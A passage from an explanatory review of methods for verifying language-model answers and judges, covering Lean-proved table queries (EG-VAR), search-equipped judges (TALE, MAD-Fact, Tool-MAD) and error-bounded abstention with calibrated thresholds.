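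5. The kernel checks the proof. If the kernel accepts it, EG-VAR marks the answer as verified. If not, the model sees the error and can try again until it reaches a step limit.

A query returns facts about cells in a table, but the question is about the world. Rules called lifts connect the two, and each table has its own. One of Ren's examples asks which crater in a table has the largest diameter. In ordinary language, the proof runs like this:

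```
Goal:    find e and v such that crater e has the largest diameter, v
Query:   largest value in the column "diameter (km)"
Result:  row r holds the largest value, 78
         row r has "cleopatra" in the column "name"
Lift:    if row r holds the largest value v in a column,
         and row r has e in the column "name",
         then crater e has the largest value, v
Answer:  e = "cleopatra", v = 78
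```

The model could propose a different crater, but no recorded result would support it, and the kernel would reject the proof.

Ren proves two theorems about this process that hold however unreliable the language model is. Theorem 3.1 states that if EG-VAR marks an answer as verified and its proof uses only permitted axioms, every observation in the proof comes from a successful tool call in the log. Everything else the proof depends on comes from EG-VAR's fixed library, Lean's standard axioms or the table's lifts. Theorem 3.2 states that every step of an accepted proof is valid under the declared axioms.

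The condition about permitted axioms is necessary because Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry` and gives only a warning. A separate script checks for this, and anyone with the proof file can run it without a language model. Ren describes the rule mkVerified, which requires an attested result, as the only way to create verified evidence. The script also accepts proofs that apply lifts directly to recorded results, but those results come from tool calls too.

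### How often EG-VAR abstains or gets the statement wrong

EG-VAR abstains if no lift covers the question, if the model can't write the formal statement, or if it reaches the step limit without a valid proof. Abstaining loses some correct answers. In one case, the table had no lift for the kind of sum the question required, so EG-VAR abstained. An agent that had the same tools but didn't have to prove its answer gave the right number.

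Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions about tables. With formal statements prepared in advance, it answered all 120 correctly using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model with the same tools but no proofs answered 114 correctly. Some of that gain came from the prepared statements. For example, one question asked which "time" had the lowest magnitude. The prepared statement specified that this meant a date, but the model without proofs gave a time of day.

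In normal use the model has to write the formal statement itself. The table shows the results as percentages of the 120 questions.

| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified and correct | 84.2 | 87.5 |
| Verified under another reasonable reading | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Verified, with the benchmark at fault | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Verified but wrongly translated | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Abstained after the kernel rejected the proof | 2.5 | 5.0 |
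| Gave up | 4.2 | 0.0 |

With Sonnet, EG-VAR gave no verified answer to eight questions. Of the 112 answers it marked as verified, four (3.6%) were plainly wrong because of a bad translation. Ren ran Opus only on nine questions that had gone wrong with Sonnet, and the percentages in the Opus column appear to be Sonnet's results with those nine replaced. Opus might have made mistakes on the other 111 questions that the column would not reflect.

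Ren reports no running times or prices, and argues that most of the work is in preparing the lifts, which is done only once per source. That work can be considerable, since a single table of country populations needed 63 lifts. A wrong lift can also lead to a valid proof of a false claim. Claude Sonnet drafted the lifts that Ren calls audited, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean checked their form. Ren reviewed acceptance rates and recurring types of error but didn't edit any individual entry, so the trusted part of the system still depends largely on the work of language models.

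### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can't show that the source is true. Ren altered a table so that Egypt had a population of 12, then asked whether Egypt or Yemen had more people. Sonnet with ordinary tools looked up both figures and still answered Egypt in all three runs, while EG-VAR proved from the altered table that the answer was Yemen. Ren counts this as a success for EG-VAR because the test measures faithfulness to the source. But Egypt does have more people, and it is sensible for a model to reject a population of 12.

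On two sets of 20 questions about altered tables, Sonnet with ordinary tools followed the table on 16 questions in one set and 18 in the other. EG-VAR and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with ordinary tools both followed it every time. Haiku's result suggests that some models don't need a proof requirement to stay faithful to a source.

The formal statement may also differ from the question. Asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies, Sonnet wrote a statement that left out "top five". EG-VAR then proved an average of 241.6 billion, when the right answer was 276.06 billion. In another case, Sonnet wrote in its notes that it would count only mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but left that condition out of its formal statement. The kernel accepted both proofs because each was valid for its formal statement.

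A companion paper, *EG-VAR*, calls these errors formalizer mistakes and separates them from gaps in the tool evidence or the deduction. *From Prompts to Proof Obligations* proposes that every such answer include a formal note stating what it claims, which source it covers and when the system must abstain. A reader could then spot the missing "top five", but only by reading the formal language or a reliable translation of it.

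Proving a perfectly translated claim may still not answer the user's question. Suppose someone asks which of two hospitals is safer, and the system proves from a table that one had fewer deaths per thousand patients. If the other hospital treats sicker patients, the death rates don't show which is safer, even if the table is accurate and the proof is valid.

### Which judgements suit these checks

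Formal checking works well for numbers, dates, counts and comparisons from a database. If an official register had a column for the date each lighthouse was first lit, a system like EG-VAR could prove whether 1887 matched the entry for Kestrel Point. If the formal statement named the right column, the system would not confuse that date with the date the foundation stone was laid, but it would still miss a misprint in the register.

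A web page is harder to use because someone first has to interpret its prose to turn it into fields. Ren hasn't tested EG-VAR on prose or on sources that disagree. Claims about causes are harder still, and GroundEval can check them only because its contract states in advance which events count as causes. The drift in the rotor blades shows how a traceable number can still leave the cause uncertain.

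These checks work worst for judgements of quality and value, because no table records whether an essay is persuasive or whether a benefit outweighs a harm. A builder could count something instead, such as the sources an essay cites, and prove the count correct. But the proof wouldn't show that the count measures quality, and a judge built this way might give higher scores to essays with padded references.

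Many verdicts mix these kinds of claim, so a judge can check the factual parts formally and mark the rest as interpretation. EG-VAR grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative, and doesn't let a conclusion have a higher grade than its weakest premise. Under this rule, a verdict that depends on a plausible interpretation would be at most plausible, even if every number in it is verified. A builder can only estimate how often the judge's interpretations are wrong, by comparing its verdicts with people's.

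## Search for models that judge other models' answers

A judge that is given a correct reference answer only has to compare two texts. Without one, it has to know the answer or look it up. A judge that can't search will miss errors about facts it doesn't know, and it may share the mistakes of the model it is judging, since both probably learned from much the same text.

*TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) measured how much web search changes a judge model's verdicts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 300 questions from each of several public sets, then judged the answers with and without search. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, GPT-3.5 marked 81% of its own answers correct without search and 64% with it. On HotpotQA, the figure fell from 86% to 50%. In one case, a model answered that Erica Campbell sings the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*. Judges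 without search accepted this, but the judge with search found that the singer was Melonie Daniels.

Three people also graded the answers from these two sets. The researchers compared their majority verdict with the judges' verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own HotpotQA answers, search raised kappa from 0.38 to 0.70. Search also raised kappa in the other 17 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. The values with search ranged from 0.41 to 0.91.

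Raw agreement rates can make a judge look better than it is. Wu and colleagues asked three people to check the verdicts of the searching judge they had used to score the 500 names. Two agreed with more than 99% of the verdicts and the third with 92%, but the third person's agreement with the other two was barely above chance. The researchers therefore treat this as only a limited check on the judge.

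TALE's harness runs three rounds of search on every answer, however sure the judge is. In each round, a model writes a query, summarises the top three results, and notes whether they support the answer and what is still missing. The first query is based only on the question, so that it isn't slanted towards the answer, but later queries draw on the notes and could be slanted. Judging one answer takes 27 seconds and costs about a fifth of a cent. Adding a fourth round made the judge less accurate.

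In some cases where TALE disagreed with the human graders, the evidence was unclear and the judge relied on what it had learned in training, even though it had been required to search.

### Choosing a tool for each pair of answers

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, studied judges that compare two answers and pick the better one. Their system first asks a model a few questions about each answer, such as whether it contains code worth running, and uses the replies to choose among three tools. A fact checker splits the answer into claims and searches the web for each, a code tool runs programs, and a maths tool uses code to check calculations. A model then uses the tool results to compare the two answers. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge without tools.

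This is selective calling. The opening questions are meant to predict a call's utility, as Wu and colleagues define it, from the type of text alone.

The table shows the percentage of times the judge picked the correct answer. The simple prompt just asks which answer is better. The longer prompt, taken from a judge called ArenaHard, also makes the model write its own answer first.

| Test and judge | Without tools | With tools |
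|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o, longer prompt | 78 | 80 |
| Competition programming, GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31 | 71 |
| Competition programming, GPT-4o, longer prompt | 38 | 72 |
| RewardMATH problems, GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75 | 93 |
| RewardMATH problems, GPT-4o, longer prompt | 88 | 93 |

The factual test used 100 questions, each with two model-written answers, one of which had one to three planted errors. Search added 18 points with the simple prompt, but switching to the longer prompt added 15 points without search. With the longer prompt, search added only two points, or about two pairs of answers. Three people who labelled the same pairs were right 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

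Running code helped much more. Each programming pair contained a known working solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Judges without tools chose the working program 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges favoured text written by a similar model. Running both programs gave the judge evidence that didn't depend on the style of the code.

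The gains in mathematics were less consistent. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools scored only about 56%, and GPT-4o with the longer prompt did better without tools. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were right more than 97% of the time without tools, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. The researchers think running the code may have introduced new errors.

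They also tried the judge on general preference tasks, which cover ordinary conversation and safety. Accuracy fell by less than two points at worst, mainly because the system used no tools on 74% of the answer pairs.

Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o optional web search and code execution without the opening questions or the rest of the structure. Its judgments did not improve notably on any of the four sets they tried, and with the longer prompt it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. The test doesn't show whether GPT-4o failed to call the tools or used them badly. A builder who adds a search tool to a judge shouldn't assume it will help, even if the same tool works well in a more structured system.

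### Mandatory, optional and adaptive search for a panel

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, compared mandatory and optional search directly. In their system, one model splits a long answer into separate claims. A panel of three agents then discusses each claim for two rounds and votes on whether it is true. All three run on the same model but have different roles, such as General Public, Critic and News Author. They speak in turn, and each can see the earlier statements and search results. The researchers tested three rules:

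- **Mandatory:** each agent must search before it speaks in the first round. In the second, the agents debate the evidence they have.
- **Optional:** each agent decides in the first round whether to search, depending on its confidence. The second round is discussion only.
- **Adaptive:** each agent decides in the first round whether to search. If all three agree, the debate ends. If they disagree, each must search before the second round.

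The main comparison used GPT-4o and five sets of claims that people had already labelled. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall. For false claims, precision is the share of claims the panel marked false that are actually false, and recall is the share of false claims that the panel marked false.

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

These are the F1 scores on false claims, which matter most to a fact-checker:

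| Set | True claims | False claims | Mandatory | Optional | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 472 | 159 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| FacToolQA | 177 | 56 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BingCheck | 100 | 42 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| FELM-WK | 99 | 85 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| FactEval-CN | 70 | 55 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Mean | | | 0.684 | 0.682 | 0.678 |

The researchers also scored the panel on true claims, which makes ten comparisons between mandatory and optional search. Mandatory search scored higher in four, all on Factcheck-Bench and FacToolQA, and optional search scored higher in the other six. Most of the differences are tiny. On BingCheck, the panel caught about 29 of the 42 false claims with optional search and about 27 with mandatory search.

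The only large difference is on Factcheck-Bench, and it may be partly an artefact. The share of false claims can be calculated from precision and recall. The optional rule's figures fit the stated mix, in which a quarter of the claims are false. The mandatory rule's figures fit a mix in which nearly a third are false, so the two rules may not have judged the same claims. A higher share of false claims raises F1 on false claims even if the judge is no better. With the stated mix, the mandatory rule's recall (79% of true claims and 87% of false ones) would give an F1 of about 0.70, which is still higher than the optional rule's, but by a smaller margin.

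Search itself helped the panel. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, banning search instead of leaving it optional lowered F1 on false claims from 0.73 to 0.57 on BingCheck and from 0.67 to 0.48 on FacToolQA. Requiring search may have added little because the agents' role descriptions already encouraged them to use tools, so agents with a choice may have searched nearly as often. The requirement also covered only the first round, so agents didn't have to look up new doubts raised in that round before voting.

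The adaptive rule had the lowest average on both true and false claims, by a small margin. It treats agreement as a sign that the panel is right, but three copies of one model can easily make the same mistake. Ning and colleagues found that the agents sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict in the first round, and the rule then ended the debate before another agent could correct it.

In one example, a second round corrected a wrong verdict. The claim, which was true but clumsily worded, was that the vaccines for chickenpox and for measles, mumps and rubella contain live but weakened viruses. All three agents first marked it false because of the wording. In the second round, one agent changed its verdict on the grounds that it had focused on unnecessary details, and the other two then changed theirs. The adaptive rule would have stopped after the first round, with the wrong verdict.

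### When the right figure doesn't settle the verdict

In an example from Ning and colleagues, a model writes that the population of the Zhuang, China's largest ethnic minority, "exceeds 18 million" according to the latest statistics. The researchers mark this claim as false and correct it to "exceeds 19 million".

The claim is literally true, because any number above 19 million is also above 18 million. But a reader would probably take it to mean that the latest figure is between 18 and 19 million, which is wrong. A search can return the right population without settling which reading the judge should use, so two judges could read the same page, agree on the number and still give opposite verdicts.

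The panel disagreed on the claim that the Arctic Ocean covers about 14.05 million square kilometres. The search results gave a range of 14.06 to 14.09 million. General Public and News Author accepted the claim because "about" allows for a small difference. Critic rejected it because the figure fell outside the range, though by less than a tenth of one percent. No agent changed its verdict in the second round, and the majority verdict matched the label of true.

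All three agents had the same evidence and ran on the same model, so their disagreement probably came from their instructions. Critic's role description required it to be "keen to pick up small differences in claims". A rule on rounding might have resolved the disagreement, but more searching would not have. A builder could specify how much error "about" permits and whether "exceeds" needs only to be literally true. Even a formal proof that traces the figure to its source would need such a rule.

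### Searching in every round

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) requires two debating agents to search in every round. One agent searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. After the first round, each agent sees the other's last answer and can rewrite its query before it searches again. The debate ends when the two agree and their answers pass automatic checks for relevance and for support from the retrieved documents. If they still disagree after three rounds, or an answer fails the checks, a third model decides.

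Rewriting the query can turn up evidence that earlier searches missed. For a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, the first searches returned only his figures for single seasons, and the agents replied that they lacked enough information. A new query for his career total of runs batted in found the number, 1,860. Under MAD-Fact's mandatory rule, the panel would have had to rely on the first round's results.

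With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD averaged 71.0% on four sets of claims, compared with 68.0% for MADKE, an earlier debate system that retrieves documents once, before the debate starts. Each set had only 200 claims, and Tool-MAD's score on each has a confidence interval of about ±6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The systems also differ in ways other than how often they search.

The researchers' other tests suggest that using varied sources matters more than rewriting the queries. Keeping the original query throughout lowered accuracy by 0 to 2.5 points, depending on the set, while giving both agents the same source lowered the average by about eight points, to 63%. More rounds didn't always help. On one set, accuracy rose until the third round and fell slightly in the fourth, much as it did in TALE.

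Live search can find evidence newer than the answer key, as with the question about China's richest billionaire. For a claim about the police department in Fort Myers, Florida, the web agent found that the police chief had recently died. This contradicted the claim, but the label dated from before the death. Jeong and colleagues compared their system only with other designs, so their results don't show whether the agents would have done as well if they could choose when to search.

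### A judge that can search or abstain

TALE and Tool-MAD search for every answer, even one that the judge could assess reliably from memory. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, search only when the judge is unsure, and let it decline to give a verdict if it remains unsure. The system works as follows:

1. The judge marks the answer true or false from memory. The software reads p, the probability that the model assigned to "true", and calculates the uncertainty U₁.
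2. If U₁ is no higher than a threshold t₁, the system accepts the verdict without searching.
3. Otherwise, the harness searches the web for the question and shows the judge the titles and extracts of the top three results. The judge gives a second verdict, with uncertainty U₂.
4. If U₂ is no higher than a second threshold t₂, the system accepts the second verdict. Otherwise it abstains and flags the case for a person.

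The uncertainty is the entropy of the verdict:

U = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

The entropy of the judge's verdict is 0.69 when p, the probability it gives that the answer is true, is 50%. The entropy is 0.06 when p is 99% or 1%, because the judge is then almost sure that the answer is true or false. The method needs these probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

To set the thresholds, the researchers collect both verdicts for about 1,000 cases with known labels. For each possible pair of thresholds, they count m, the number of verdicts the system would accept, and w, the number of those that are wrong. The observed error rate is w/m, but this may be low by luck. They therefore calculate an upper limit, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of R that solves:

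Σ C(m, k) · Rᵏ · (1 − R)ᵐ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to w

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of m. The left side is the probability of w or fewer errors if the true error rate is R. If the true rate were above the bound, w or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

Suppose a builder will tolerate errors in up to 20% of accepted verdicts. If one pair of thresholds accepts 500 verdicts and 80 are wrong, the observed error rate is 16% and the bound is about 19%, so the pair qualifies. If another pair accepts 100 verdicts and 16 are wrong, the observed rate is the same, but the bound is about 23% because the estimate from a smaller sample is less certain, so that pair doesn't qualify. The system uses the qualifying pair that accepts the most verdicts.

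This calibration keeps the bound valid under selective calling even when the judge's confidence is a poor signal. If a judge is often confident and wrong, its confident errors raise w, which makes the threshold stricter, so the system abstains more.

The bound limits the average error rate but doesn't guarantee that any particular verdict is correct. If the judge has high confidence in the incorrect claim that the Kestrel Point lamp was first lit in 1887, it will accept that date without searching, and the error will count toward the permitted 20%.

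### What the error bound assumes

The proof requires the labelled cases and the future cases to be independent draws from the same source. A builder has to calibrate again after changing the judge, the model under review or the type of question, or if search results get worse. When the researchers repeated their searches about three months later, more than half of the combined results appeared in only one of the two searches, but the error rate stayed below the limit.

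For the bound to limit actual errors, the labels must also be correct. In the main tests, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, set the labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so the bound limits disagreement with that model. The labelling method also affects how many verdicts the system accepts. In one test on the question set NQ-Open with a 15% error limit, the system accepted 56% of verdicts with these labels, but none when the labels required an exact match with the reference.

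The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system searches up to a million pairs and picks the best, so some may qualify by luck. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and test a correction that makes the guarantee hold for the chosen pair. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and an error limit of 20%, the correction reduced the share of verdicts accepted from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The share fell by seven points on one easier set and stayed the same on another.

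The correction is much stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. Without it, the average error rate still stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set, but the proof doesn't strictly cover the uncorrected system.

### How much retrieval helped the judge

The researchers also measured the judges' accuracy before applying any thresholds. The table shows two of the four judges. Each cell gives the percentage of correct verdicts, first from memory, then with retrieval.

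| Judge and model under review | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B judging Qwen3-8B | 71 → 84 | 54 → 79 | 44 → 88 | 58 → 76 |
| Qwen3-14B judging Qwen3-8B | 78 → 86 | 61 → 77 | 65 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Qwen3-8B judging Llama-3.1-70B | 78 → 81 | 63 → 71 | 61 → 77 | 65 → 69 |
| Qwen3-14B judging Llama-3.1-70B | 78 → 82 | 64 → 72 | 66 → 77 | 67 → 72 |

Retrieval improved accuracy in every case, including for the two judges not shown. The largest gain, from 44% to 88%, came when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers on PopQA. Without retrieval, it did worse than a coin toss, probably because it accepted many of the errors it had made when answering. The gain was only four points when Qwen3-14B judged the much larger Llama model on TriviaQA, where it was already right 78% of the time without retrieval.

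In one case, Qwen3-14B accepted the answer that Chad is the North African country with a plain green flag, and described Chad's flag as a solid green rectangle. After a search, it correctly rejected the answer and named Libya, in agreement with the answer key. Libya replaced its green flag in 2011, so the question was out of date. The retrieved page described the old flag in the past tense, but the model didn't object to the question.

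Retrieval also allowed the system to accept many more verdicts. With Qwen3-8B judging its own answers and an error limit of 20%, the share accepted on HotpotQA rose from 5% to 74%. But the system accepted 57% when the researchers used the second prompt and left the space for search results empty, so part of the gain did not come from evidence. The second prompt tells the judge to look for support or contradiction in the results, which may make it more careful even when there are none. On TriviaQA, the system accepted 59% without search, 83% with the empty space and 100% with real results. To learn what search adds, a builder should therefore test the same prompt without results, as well as the judge's original prompt.

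Retrieval made this judge less certain on 14% to 29% of answers, depending on the question set. Sometimes that is the right response, because the sources disagree or cover only part of the question. With the second threshold, the judge then abstains, whereas under a plain rule to search before the verdict, it would still have to answer.

A 20% error rate is high for a judge whose verdicts will rank or train other models. When the error limit was 5%, no judge in the main tests gave a verdict on more than 21% of the cases, and most gave almost none. The judges had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, so stronger models could presumably give verdicts on more cases.

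### Tone, helpfulness and values

On general preference tasks, a fact check can lead a judge to the wrong choice. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 pairs of answers on which their system had used tools and chosen wrongly, and found that it had used an unsuitable tool in nine. In some of those nine, one answer complied with a dangerous request and the other refused. The system fact-checked both and chose the more accurate one, although the benchmark favoured the refusal. The facts may well have been correct, but accurate instructions can make a harmful answer worse.

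A judge can't tell which of two factual answers is more helpful from accuracy alone. In Ning and colleagues' example, a user asks for China's largest ethnic minority. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but gives an outdated population. The other names the Han, who are the majority, and describes them accurately. Each answer contains one false claim, but the second gets the main point wrong. A search can find both errors, but the judge still has to decide which matters more.

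The researchers estimate a claim's importance by counting how many of three strong models include it in their own answers. They also reward answers that cover more of the important claims. On 250 questions, 91% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's claims were correct when weighted by importance, the highest share among nine models, but it came last overall because it covered the least. GPT-4-Turbo came first overall, with 88% correct. A user who needs a short, safe answer might prefer the opposite order. The ranking depends on how much weight the builder gives to completeness, which can't be determined from search results.

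Tone and values are even harder to check with a search. A judge could look up a company's style guide, but it would still have to decide whether a reply to a grieving customer sounds cold. On a contested political question, a search can find survey results and the arguments on each side, but people who accept the same facts may still disagree about which answer is better. Findeis and colleagues mostly tested pairs on which experts agree, so their results provide little evidence about such cases.

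If a rule forces a search before every verdict, a model judging tone may look up something marginally relevant and cite it as though it supported the score. A builder can avoid this by splitting the verdict, as with formal checks, so that the model must search only for the factual items and scores the rest separately.
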